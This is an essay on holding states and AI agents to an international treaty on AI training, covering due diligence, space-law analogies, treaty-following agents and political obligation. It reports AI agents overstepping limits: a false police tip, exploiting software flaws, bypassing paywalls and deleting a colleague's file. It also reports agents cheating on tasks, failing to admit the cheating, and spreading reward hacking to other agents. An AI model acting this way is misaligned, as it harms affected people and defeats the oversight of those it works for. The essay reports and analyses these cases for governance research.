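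A state could still be responsible for failing to prevent the breach. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from causing harm from its territory or while under its control. In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice did not determine who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

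The Court drew the same distinction between committing an act and failing to prevent it in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It did not attribute the massacre at Srebrenica to Serbia. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb army and knew there was a serious risk of genocide.

A failure of due diligence is an omission by the state itself. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, argue that attributing such an omission is far more straightforward than governments seem to realise. Attribution requires showing what the state should have done, but not that a hacker or an AI agent was acting for the state.

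That is harder to establish for harm online. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, describe the law as a patchwork of protective obligations, so the steps a state must take depend on which obligation applies. The Commission's articles on transboundary harm deal mainly with physical consequences, such as pollution or flooding. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, most states that have taken a position accept that due diligence applies online. Recent climate law also supports a duty to regulate private actors, which Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, identifies as the opinion's "golden thread".

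Due diligence requires a state to use the means it has to act on dangers it knows about or should know about, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. A state may learn of an AI agent's conduct very late. On 18 July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form during an automated exercise in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but did not know where it came from until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's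 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Although they do not by themselves show that any state broke international law, they show that a company with full records of its agent's actions can take more than two months to notice one of them. A government without those records could plausibly say that it had no way of knowing what the agent had done.

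A prohibited training run would be easier to notice than a web form because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but it could be over in about a week. Each published incident makes it harder for a government to call the next one unforeseeable.

### A clause modelled on space law

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise their activities. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies.

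Someone relying on Article VI does not have to prove that the state instructed the company. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US regulator refused permission. The regulator later fined Swarm $900,000. Under Article VI, the United States was internationally responsible for the satellites even though the company had defied it.

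The example treaty could include a similar clause making each party responsible for all AI training on its territory, whoever or whatever carries it out, and requiring the party to authorise and continuously supervise that training. It would cover Agent C. Because the clause applies to an activity, a party could not escape it by arguing that no human had built C or that C was not a legal entity. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a broader version, which would make parties responsible for treaty violations by any agent operating from their territory.

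Article VI leaves two terms undefined, "national activities" and the "appropriate" state that must supervise a company. With satellites, this causes trouble when a company registers in one country and launches from another. An AI agent might have a developer in one country, servers in a second and a customer in a third. The drafters should therefore make the state that hosts the chips responsible for training, and make the operator's home state responsible too, so that a company cannot escape supervision by renting chips abroad.

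AI agents will be harder to supervise than rockets, which are difficult to launch unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a batch of records containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic found that one in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks selected 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Few governments could search on that scale, and a party might reasonably refuse to answer for every action of every agent on its territory. Clause 1 covers only large training runs, which are far fewer, so it is more realistic to hold a party responsible for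 those.

### Duties or rights for the agent itself

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI agents do not need legal personality and that granting it could be harmful. An agent's acts can be attributed to a state based on what the agent does for the state and how the state controls it, even if the agent is not a legal person. If the agent had international personality, the state could claim that only the agent had broken the law. States could still create this status if they wished, as they have for international organisations. But companies generally lack international personality, which makes the case for giving it to AI agents harder to make.

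A related proposal, law-following AI, would have domestic law treat an agent as a "legal actor" with duties but no rights. The law could then forbid the agent itself from committing fraud, for example, and require developers to build agents that refuse to commit it. A court could rule an agent's conduct unlawful without first finding a guilty person, which would help when the agent did something that would be a crime for a person but no human had intended it. Under the example treaty, a party could use this approach to forbid C from starting an unlicensed run.

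An actor with duties but no rights, however, has no property to lose, so fining it would accomplish nothing. Enforcement would depend on the agent's design, on someone's ability to switch it off, or on penalties for the people responsible for it. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for giving advanced AI systems some rights as well, including rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument is largely strategic and does not require AI systems to be conscious. If humans can shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs, the system has a reason to attack first, and so do humans who expect it to. Rights to trade and keep the proceeds would give both sides something to lose from a conflict.

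Salib and Goldstein's argument requires the system to expect that humans will respect its rights, and to gain more from trade than from taking what it wants. The argument would be less convincing for a system powerful enough to take over. In the example treaty, property rights would give the court something to seize, but C could also use its money to buy chips. The parties can enforce clause 1 without deciding whether to grant these rights, since they can hold the host state responsible either way. Whether an agent deserves a say in the rules is a separate question of fairness.

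### Which copy is bound?

Any rule that binds an agent directly has to specify what the agent is. Suppose the treaty's court orders C to stop training. The order might apply to C's weights, the numbers produced by training that largely determine a model's behaviour. But a thousand companies might be running the same weights for harmless purposes, and the order would cover all of them. If the order applied only to one running instance, the operator could shut that instance down and start another. If it applied to the whole system, including its instructions, memory and tools, somebody would have to decide how much the system could change before it became a different agent.

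Agents that merge or collaborate can also get around a limit set for each agent. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations and three agents each contribute 4 × 10²³ to one model, no agent exceeds the limit, although the model has used 1.2 × 10²⁴. The treaty should therefore count each model's operations across all contributors.

Registration would solve part of this problem, though an agent built for unlicensed training is unlikely to register. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could name the model families or individual instances it covers. *How to Count AIs* proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, which could own property and be sued. A court could then name the corporation in its order, regardless of which copies of the agent were running.

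Identifying the agent matters much less if the host state is held responsible. The Court could rule against Albania without knowing who had laid the mines. Similarly, an inspector who finds an unlicensed run in a data centre does not need to know whether C, a copy of C or three cooperating agents started it. Identification matters more when an agent acts remotely, because investigators may be unable to trace its actions to any country.

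### Agents C and D, and an agent with no owner

C runs on a party's territory and D runs in State A. A harder case is an agent whose company has dissolved and that rents servers with money it earns online. Except where noted, the table covers cases in which no state has deployed any of these three agents.

| Rule | Agent C | Agent D | Agent with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| International criminal law | Does not apply to C; may apply to people who use it | Same as for C | Does not apply to the agent; there may be nobody to prosecute |
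| A party's own legislation | Can bind C's operator, or C itself if the law treats agents as legal actors | Does not bind D in State A; may bind an operator from a party | Applies to servers in that party; nobody may be available to punish |
| Attribution | The host state, if it deploys, instructs or controls C, or adopts its conduct | State A, on the same conditions | No state, unless one adopts the conduct |
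| Due diligence | The host state must take reasonable steps against harm to other states | State A has the same general duty | Each state hosting it, once it knows or should know |
| Clause modelled on Article VI | The host state is responsible for the training | State A is not bound; an operator's home state may be | Any party where the training takes place |

Under existing rules, a company in State A could use D to train a model at a hundred times the limit without anyone breaking international law. The company has no duty under the treaty, and State A has not accepted clause 1. If State A's army ran D, the training would be attributable to State A but would still not breach clause 1. State A might breach its duty of due diligence if it failed to take reasonable precautions and the model then harmed people abroad, but by then the training would be over.

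There may be nobody responsible inside the treaty's area either. If a private agent causes harm that its host state could not reasonably have foreseen, no state has broken its duty of due diligence. Domestic courts may still order a company to pay damages. However, HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note on another break-in by OpenAI's agents, finds it unclear who is responsible for an agent's acts. If the agent has no owner, there may be nobody to sue. An agent could also move between countries faster than their governments exchange warnings, in which case no government would be in breach because each had acted reasonably.

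A clause modelled on Article VI would make the host party responsible for any unlicensed training the agent carried out in these cases, even if the party had taken every reasonable precaution. It would not cover other harm, such as a break-in at a hospital, unless the drafters extended it beyond training. It also would not make State A responsible for D.

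## Building the treaty into AI agents when they are made

Holding a party responsible for Agent C gives its government a reason to prevent an unlicensed training run, but the run may be over before any official hears of it. The parties could also require developers to build agents that refuse to start such a run. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes such agents, which loyally follow instructions unless the goal, or a step towards it, would breach a designated treaty.

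The proposal adapts law-following AI to international law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain why supporters of law-following AI think it is most needed in AI agents working for governments. Many human officials refuse unlawful orders out of conscience or because they fear prison or disgrace. An AI agent designed only to do what its government intends would have none of these reasons to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people asked humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines agreed far more often.

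Agents like that would make treaties harder to trust. If a party's agent broke the training limit, the other 189 parties could not easily tell whether the government had ordered it, and an innocent government would struggle to prove that it had not. If the agents refuse to breach the treaty, inspectors can concentrate on how a party builds and tests them. They then need to see much less of the agents' daily work, which may involve military and intelligence secrets.

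### How an agent would check its own plans

The designated text could be an ordinary treaty in digital form. Because AI models can read very long documents, the drafters could also make it far more detailed than usual, with rules for particular data centres or rules that apply only once a certain technology exists. But a longer text is harder to negotiate, and its clauses are more likely to conflict.

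*Treaty-Following AI* sketches a decision process for agents that reason in writing before they act:

1. The agent looks for possible treaty problems in the goal or in its plan.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach.
3. It works out the plausible readings of that provision.
4. If the text is still unclear, it consults other relevant law and the rulings of the treaty's court, and ranks the readings.
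5. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows.
6. It refuses if the risk is too high, and may suggest another plan. Otherwise it proceeds.

Suppose the limit in clause 1 is 10²⁴ operations. A party's weather service asks its agent to train two models, using 6 × 10²³ operations each, and then merge them. Each run is below the limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁴. Clause 1 does not say whether to count them together, but the agent finds a ruling in which the court added up the stages of a similar project. The agent estimates a 70 per cent chance of a breach. The allowed risk is 5 per cent, so it refuses and offers to apply for a licence.

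Small risks add up, even when every agent stays within the risk allowed for each decision. If agents go ahead with 1,000 borderline plans that each have a 4 per cent chance of breaching the treaty, the parties should expect about 40 breaches. The drafters could limit the total risk agents may take in a year as well as the risk they may take in each decision.

A full legal review of every action would be slow and expensive. Most people stay out of legal trouble by habit and call a lawyer only when they are unsure, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could do much the same. They could also reuse the stored reasoning of agents that had faced similar cases, or ask specialised legal agents. Asking a human lawyer each time would sacrifice much of the speed that makes agents useful.

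By default, agents would interpret the text under the Vienna Convention's rules, which give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The drafters should therefore state the purpose of clause 1. If they supply only a number, an agent may find a plan that stays within the number but defeats its purpose.

An agent's reading governs its own conduct but does not bind the court or another party. The agents of 190 governments might still read clause 1 differently, each leaning towards its own government, because the usual training methods tend to make models agree with their users. Clause 4 helps because the court can publish rulings that every agent has to apply.

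Refusal suits some clauses better than others. It can prevent an unlicensed run or stop an agent from hiding records from inspectors under clause 2, but it does not ensure that anyone pays their share of the budget under clause 3. *Treaty-Following AI* envisages treaties that compel agents to act as well as restrain them.

### A technical constraint instead of a duty

Clause 1 puts a duty on states. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes using the treaty's text as a technical limit on the goals an agent accepts and the means it uses. AI companies already do something similar when they train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification. The agent would consult the treaty but have no duties under it, whereas law-following AI would give agents duties of their own.

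The design also does not rely on an agent's respect for law or fear of punishment. An agent that obeyed only to avoid sanctions on its government would break the treaty whenever it expected the breach to stay secret. A treaty-following agent has to determine whether an action is lawful, regardless of the consequences of a breach.

Building the treaty into agents is useful for reaching outsiders, since a text can constrain an agent without binding the state that runs it. A state could run treaty-following agents without joining the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the text could even be a non-binding agreement that agents treat as strict law.

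The effect on State B could be larger. If it secedes with a data centre whose agents follow the treaty, those agents would still refuse to start an unlicensed run on independence day, even though the law of succession may leave State B free of clause 1. Their refusal would cover much of the period before State B can accept the treaty, and would last until somebody replaced or retrained them. State B's government may resent equipment that enforces a treaty it has not accepted.

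An agent may also keep enforcing a rule that everybody else has given up. For example, once ordinary school computers exceed the limit, treaty-following agents would still refuse to run classroom projects without a licence. O'Keefe and colleagues report a related worry from the workshop, that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that automation could lead to strict enforcement of rules that authorities had rarely applied. Agents should therefore look up the current text, with its amendments, from a source that the treaty's institutions certify, because if developers train the original limit into them, every amendment will require retraining.

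### Which agents to include

*Treaty-Following AI* sets out three possible scopes and concentrates on agents that states deploy.

| Scope | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Some state agents | Agents in chosen fields, such as those that run government data centres | Agents in other departments, which could do the same work |
| All state agents | Every agent a party's government deploys | Companies' agents, and Agent C if no government deploys it |
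| Every agent on a party's territory | Government and private agents, including C | Agent D, and agents that a party's government or companies run abroad |

The narrowest scope is the easiest to accept but also the easiest to evade. If only the energy ministry's agents follow the treaty, the defence ministry's agents can start a prohibited training run. Covering all state agents prevents that, but most advanced AI comes from companies, and a government could buy the finished model from a company whose agents are not covered.

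The broadest scope requires domestic law, because companies cannot make treaties. Each party would have to ban companies from deploying agents that do not follow the treaty or the national law implementing it. A party could also use its own treaty-following agents to police private ones. That would increase the burden on governments, and a poor country with many small AI firms might struggle to carry it.

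Even the broadest scope covers only agents within a country's borders. *Law-Following AI 3* describes how an agent could get around a deal by using another agent. Two companies agree to share their profits from advanced AI. One company's agent creates a subagent, which earns money and posts cheques directly to that company's shareholders. The money never passes through the company, so the other company has trouble claiming its share.

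Similarly, a party's agent might hire Agent D to do its training in State A. The post proposes covering every sufficiently advanced agent that a party trains, uses, benefits from or deploys. The party then could not use D's model, wherever D had trained it. The post also suggests inspection by a neutral body bound to secrecy, and a rule that resolves ambiguities in favour of more constraint on agents. That rule would have settled the weather service's case without a probability estimate.

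### How well agents reason about treaties

In 2024 the organisers of the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented case before a mock International Court of Justice, asked the researchers Damien Charlotin and Niccolò Ridi to test AI models. According to ILSA's *From Bench Briefs to Bots* (2025), Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o generated ten complete written arguments, which were entered in the 2025 competition and marked by judges who did not know who had written them. The arguments received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that the judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

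The same paper describes a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o, like student judges, followed precedent closely and was not swayed by a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, whereas professional judges were less bound by precedent. GPT-4o's behavior might be a strength in an agent that has to apply the court's rulings on clause 1.

*Treaty-Following AI* infers from a 2025 study that an agent's account of its legal reasoning may not match how it reached its conclusion. In that study, *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis asked models whether particular rules had become customary law. The models could describe the correct method and gave plausible-looking answers. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, the models turned out to have searched the general literature and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit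 groups.

The parties could test an agent on thousands of cases until they all accepted its answers, without knowing how it produced them. This is reasonable for a short-term agreement about familiar technology, but riskier for a permanent treaty, because the agents will keep meeting cases that no test anticipated. The argument for relying on tests is that people trust human judges whose decisions are consistent, even though nobody can read a judge's mind. The objection is that a judge and the people who drafted a law probably share the same basic concepts, while an AI model may not share them.

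Deeks and Hollis also warn that states may try to influence models by filling their training data with favourable statements of the law. A party that wanted a loose reading of clause 1 could assert in hundreds of official papers that merged models do not count together. Certified rulings from the treaty's court would be harder to manipulate.

All this evidence comes from models that are several generations old. O'Keefe and colleagues note that results have improved quickly. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Legal skill may therefore be a smaller problem than compliance, since an agent that understands clause 1 perfectly may still break it.

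### How often agents follow rules

Until recently, few researchers measured whether agents obey the law while they work. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that no known benchmark tested this systematically. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that an agent's final answer does not show whether the agent checked its authorisation or applied the required safeguards along the way. A finished model likewise looks the same whether or not its builder had a licence, so inspectors need records of the process.

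*ScrapeBench* (2026) tested agents on websites that forbid scraping, the automated collection of their content, in their terms of service or in a file that programs can read. Under neutral prompts, agents complied less than 5 per cent of the time. This result measures what agents do by default, whereas a treaty-following agent would be trained and instructed to look for the relevant rule before acting. The test therefore shows that compliance has to be built in, but not how well that would work.

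In hacking tests of agents that had explicit rules, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it left the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. When researchers asked the models about the behaviour afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so inspectors could not rely on agents to report their own breaches.

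Newer models can do much better. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

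| Cheating rate | Expected cases in a million runs |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 80,000 |
| 62.8% | 628,000 |

Cheating on a task or deleting a colleague's file does not breach the example treaty, and most agents will never have a reason to start a huge training run. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rate does not predict how often they would cheat in everyday work. But a failure rate that would be excellent for an office assistant could still produce thousands of failures among a million agents, and a single successful breach of clause 1 might create the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

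*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. This seems a good reason for caution, but the parties would learn more by testing agents on clause 1 itself, with realistic requests to start unlicensed runs.

### Agents built by other agents

Agent C has no human maker. Even if the first treaty-following agents work well, somebody has to make sure the agents they build follow the treaty too.

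Suppose each generation passes the constraint to the next with probability 0.99. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the constraint survives *n* generations with probability 0.99ⁿ. After 100 generations this is about 0.37, so the constraint has probably disappeared. Human generations last decades, but AI agents might produce a hundred generations within a few years.

The calculation also covers only one line of descent. If 1,000 agents each build one successor, about ten of those successors will lack the constraint.

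In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution's aims stable for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors understand the founders differently. Digital systems can avoid this drift. Their operators can store exact copies in many places and use error correction to repair any that decay. When a question arises that the founders did not foresee, they can run the original system again and ask it. They can also compare every new system with the original.

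Comparing each agent only with its parent would be much weaker, because inspectors might approve a hundred small changes that together removed the constraint. Comparing each agent with a fixed reference keeps the accumulated change visible. For the example treaty, the reference could include a stored copy of an early agent that the parties trusted and a set of test cases with answers approved by the court. Some cases should stay secret so that developers cannot train agents to pass them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

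If the check catches 99 per cent of the failures, and inspectors repair those before the new agent builds anything, the chance that a generation loses the constraint unnoticed falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

| Generations | Constraint has survived, no check | Constraint has survived, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |

These figures still assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when they saw it labelled as rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent went on to cheat on a different problem,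 compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid studied agents that shared their work rather than agents that built successors, but the results suggest that failures may come in clusters. If so, inspectors should repair a failed agent and also keep its work away from other agents. The check could also fail if the inspectors' AI tools come from the same family of models as the agents they examine, because the tools may share the agents' weaknesses and fail to detect the resulting failures.

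The check also has to cover every new agent, because an agent that has lost the constraint may build successors without submitting them to it. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue chosen aims and that no outside power disrupts the institution. Neither assumption is safe for the example treaty while State A remains outside it. A fixed reference will also preserve any mistake it contains, so it should include the procedure for amending the treaty.

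### Why an agent cannot simply prove its successor safe

It would be better if an agent could prove, before switching on a successor, that the successor would never breach the treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a mathematical obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is acceptable. To build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system, the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves acceptable is acceptable, because it cannot foresee everything the successor will do. That amounts to proving that its own system never proves anything false.

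Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. A consistent system that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could approve only an even weaker one, so reliability would decline over the generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions, and later researchers found that agents reasoning with probabilities can trust their successors more fully.

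The obstacle has limited practical force because today's agents are trained networks that do not act on formal proofs. It also concerns an agent vouching for all the reasoning of an equal, so engineers can still prove a narrow fact about a simple program, such as that it never starts a large job without a valid licence code. Such a program can be kept separate from the agent and built into the computers the agent runs on.

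### Registration, licences and chips

A new agent has to run somewhere, which gives the parties several chances to catch it:

- **Registration.** Data centres could refuse to run advanced agents that are not on a public register. Each entry would record who built the agent, which agent it descends from and whether it passed the check against the reference.
- **Licensing.** A licence under clause 1 could require the finished model to follow the treaty and to pass the treaty's tests before anyone deploys it.
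- **Hardware.** Large computing clusters could contain locks that block big training jobs without a licence code.

Clause 1 would cover Agent C if its builder trained it from scratch with more than the permitted computing, but not if the builder adapted an existing model. If the adaptation took 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the limit, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would finish it in roughly 17 hours. That much further training might also be enough to weaken a constraint. The duty to register should therefore depend on what an agent can do, regardless of how much computing went into its latest version.

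A government that wanted to cheat could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and run a different one in secret. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that even if every party publishes the text its agents follow, the other parties still have to verify that the agents in use continue to follow it. Building the treaty into agents therefore reduces the need for inspection but does not remove it.

Hardware locks are useful because they do not depend on the agent's judgement. If agents wrongly tried to start 100 unlicensed runs and a lock stopped 95 of them, five would go ahead. The lock adds this protection only if it fails for different reasons than the agents do, so the agents it restrains should not manage it. Like a ban on chip sales, a lock will probably protect less as algorithms improve.

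### What still misses Agent D

None of these measures applies in State A. If D is a copy of a model that a company in a party's territory made, it may still have the constraint and may refuse to breach the treaty, even though State A never joined. But State A's engineers could retrain D to remove the constraint. If they built D themselves, it probably never had the constraint.

The treaty could also require the parties' agents not to help D, so they would decline to rent it computing power, supply it with data or take on part of its training. As agents come to handle more of the world's trade, this could cut D off more thoroughly than a ban that customs officers enforce, and it would add to the pressure on State A. These refusals would matter much less if State A had enough chips and data of its own, because D could then train a model far above the limit even if every agent in the other 190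 countries obeyed the treaty.

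## Whether latecomers can be fairly bound

Suppose every method described so far worked, and both State B and Agent C complied with the treaty. State B's citizens might still call it unfair to be bound by a treaty they had no part in making. Agent C might too, if it can be wronged.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem within a single country, by asking why people have a moral duty to obey laws they did not make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) reports that none of the many answers is widely accepted. Tacit consent, fair play and a natural duty to support just institutions are the easiest answers to apply to a treaty.

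### Consent by staying

John Locke argued in 1690 that people consent to a government merely by being in its territory. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and would drown if he left, and whose staying therefore does not show that he consents to the captain's authority.

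Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government can have, but that governments very rarely have it. In his view, silence implies consent only when people believe they have a choice. His clearest example of such consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

A state that accedes to the example treaty resembles that foreigner, because its government can read all four clauses first. Someone born in State B in year 45 is more like the man on the ship. Because the treaty has no withdrawal clause, its drafters also cannot treat a party's staying as evidence that it still agrees.

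The philosopher Harry Beran would replace tacit consent by formally asking each person to accept or refuse the duty to obey. Those who refused could emigrate, secede or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. That might work for some laws, but such a territory would defeat the purpose of clause 1 if anybody there could train any AI system.

### Benefits nobody asked for

H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited, even if the beneficiaries never consented. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. If 190 countries forgo unlicensed training and State B is safer as a result, State B owes them the same restraint.

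Robert Nozick objected that if benefiting from a scheme created a duty to contribute, a group could put anyone under an obligation by giving them something. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. He thought a resident who had sometimes enjoyed the programmes but never agreed to take part would have no duty to give up a day. John Simmons adds that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it, and that nobody can refuse a good such as national defence.

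George Klosko argues that some goods matter so much that merely receiving them creates a duty to help provide them. The good must be worth the burden it places on recipients, they must need it for a satisfactory life, and the scheme must share its burdens fairly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes Klosko's case of a resident who enjoys the safety of a local protection scheme but finds it too burdensome to help. Most people think the resident should help. Critics reply that the reason may have little to do with fairness and more to do with a general duty to help supply essential goods.

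Protection from dangerous AI is closer to defence than to entertainment, so Nozick's example is not decisive against the treaty. State B could more plausibly argue that the treaty fails Klosko's own conditions, either because the danger is exaggerated and the limit is not worth the burden, or because other countries fixed its budget share before it existed.

Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law*, argues that fair play can give states a moral duty to obey international law, but only if they accept its benefits. On this view, Simmons's objections do not apply to states, which is plausible because a foreign ministry knows which rules benefit its country and which states follow them. State B would accept a benefit by buying chips that only parties may buy. If it bought none, it would still receive the benefit of a safer world, but it would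 not have accepted that benefit, so fair play would give it no duty to obey.

### The duty to support just institutions

Rawls also thought that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". This duty doesn't depend on consent or benefits, so it covers latecomers as well as founders. But Simmons asks why people should support their own institutions in particular. A Norwegian with a duty to support justice might do more good by supporting a poorer country's courts than Norway's.

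One reply is that people who live close together need common rules because they disagree about what justice requires. If each person acts on their own judgement, the others will see it as an imposition. This reply works rather well for AI training, because reasonable governments could choose different limits and developers could move to the country with the loosest ones. A dangerous model could also harm people anywhere, so one country's choice can affect even distant countries. And while a person can choose among many just countries to support, only one treaty has 190 parties.

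State B could still say that it will license training itself, just as strictly. It might then satisfy the natural duty without the treaty's court or budget, though other countries would need some way to check that it was doing so. Lefkowitz argues similarly in *Publications in Philosophy of International Law* that states must obey international law if and only if they realise justice better by following it than by using their own judgement. On that test, State B's duty could differ from clause to clause, and it could lapse if the training limit became obsolete.

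David Estlund tries to combine natural duty with consent. An agreement to become a slave creates no obligation, and Estlund argues that refusing an authority one ought to accept is void in the same way. On this view, State B could not escape a reasonable limit by refusing it. Critics wonder whether consent is still needed, because the reasons State B ought to agree may be enough to bind it on their own.

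### Jefferson's nineteen years

A treaty can also outlive everyone who was an adult when their government joined. In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson denied that one generation can bind the next. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden it with debts for those who follow.

To work out how long a generation's promises could last, Jefferson first imagined people who all turned 21 on the same day and all died 34 years later. They could take on a 34-year debt at 21, but only a one-year debt at 54. Real generations overlap, so Jefferson let a promise last until most of the adults alive when it was made had died. Using a table by the French naturalist Comte de Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people died, he calculated that half the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and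 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires then, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson imagined a French generation that borrows from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. That is about 5 per cent a year on the debt once it has compounded for 19 years (5 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 12.6). The borrowers spend the money on food and drink and leave other people to pay. Treaty-makers could do much the same by setting low budget shares for the first 19 years and high ones afterwards.

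Jefferson argued that the right to repeal a law is not enough to keep later generations free. Faction, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from repealing it, so he considered an expiry date easier to use. His argument is stronger for the example treaty, which the parties can end only unanimously. Under his rule, the treaty would have expired in year 19, eleven years before State B seceded.

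In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison replied that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who use the improvements can owe something in return. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people for generations and may take more than 19 years to repay. Fairness requires only that the burdens one generation passes on do not exceed the benefits.

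Madison also feared that at each expiry, property rights would lapse unless a legislature renewed them in time, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. His solution was to infer assent from anyone who did not positively dissent. Without tacit assent, even majority rule would fail, because everyone would first have to agree that the majority may decide, as would each person who later came of age.

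The argument from benefits is the stronger part of Madison's reply. If the training limit prevents a catastrophe, people born in year 45 owe the founders a great deal, though nobody can measure the value of an averted disaster as they could measure the value of a canal. Hume's objection applies to the argument from silence, which Madison adopted partly because the alternatives seemed worse. Madison also liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

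The drafters could apply each view where it does the least harm. Budget shares and voting rules could expire every 19 years, since failing to renew them would cause an argument about money. The prohibition in clause 1 should stay in force until the parties change it, because even a one-week lapse might be long enough for a banned training run.

### The calculation for agents that do not die

Jefferson's calculation assumes a population of constant size, so when half of the original adults have died, half of the living adults are newcomers. Among AI agents, the date when half of the original agents are gone can be very different from the date when newcomers make up half of the population.

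| Population | Half the original members are gone | Half the current members are latecomers |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson's adults | 19 years | 19 years |
| Agents that nobody deletes, constant number | Never | Never |
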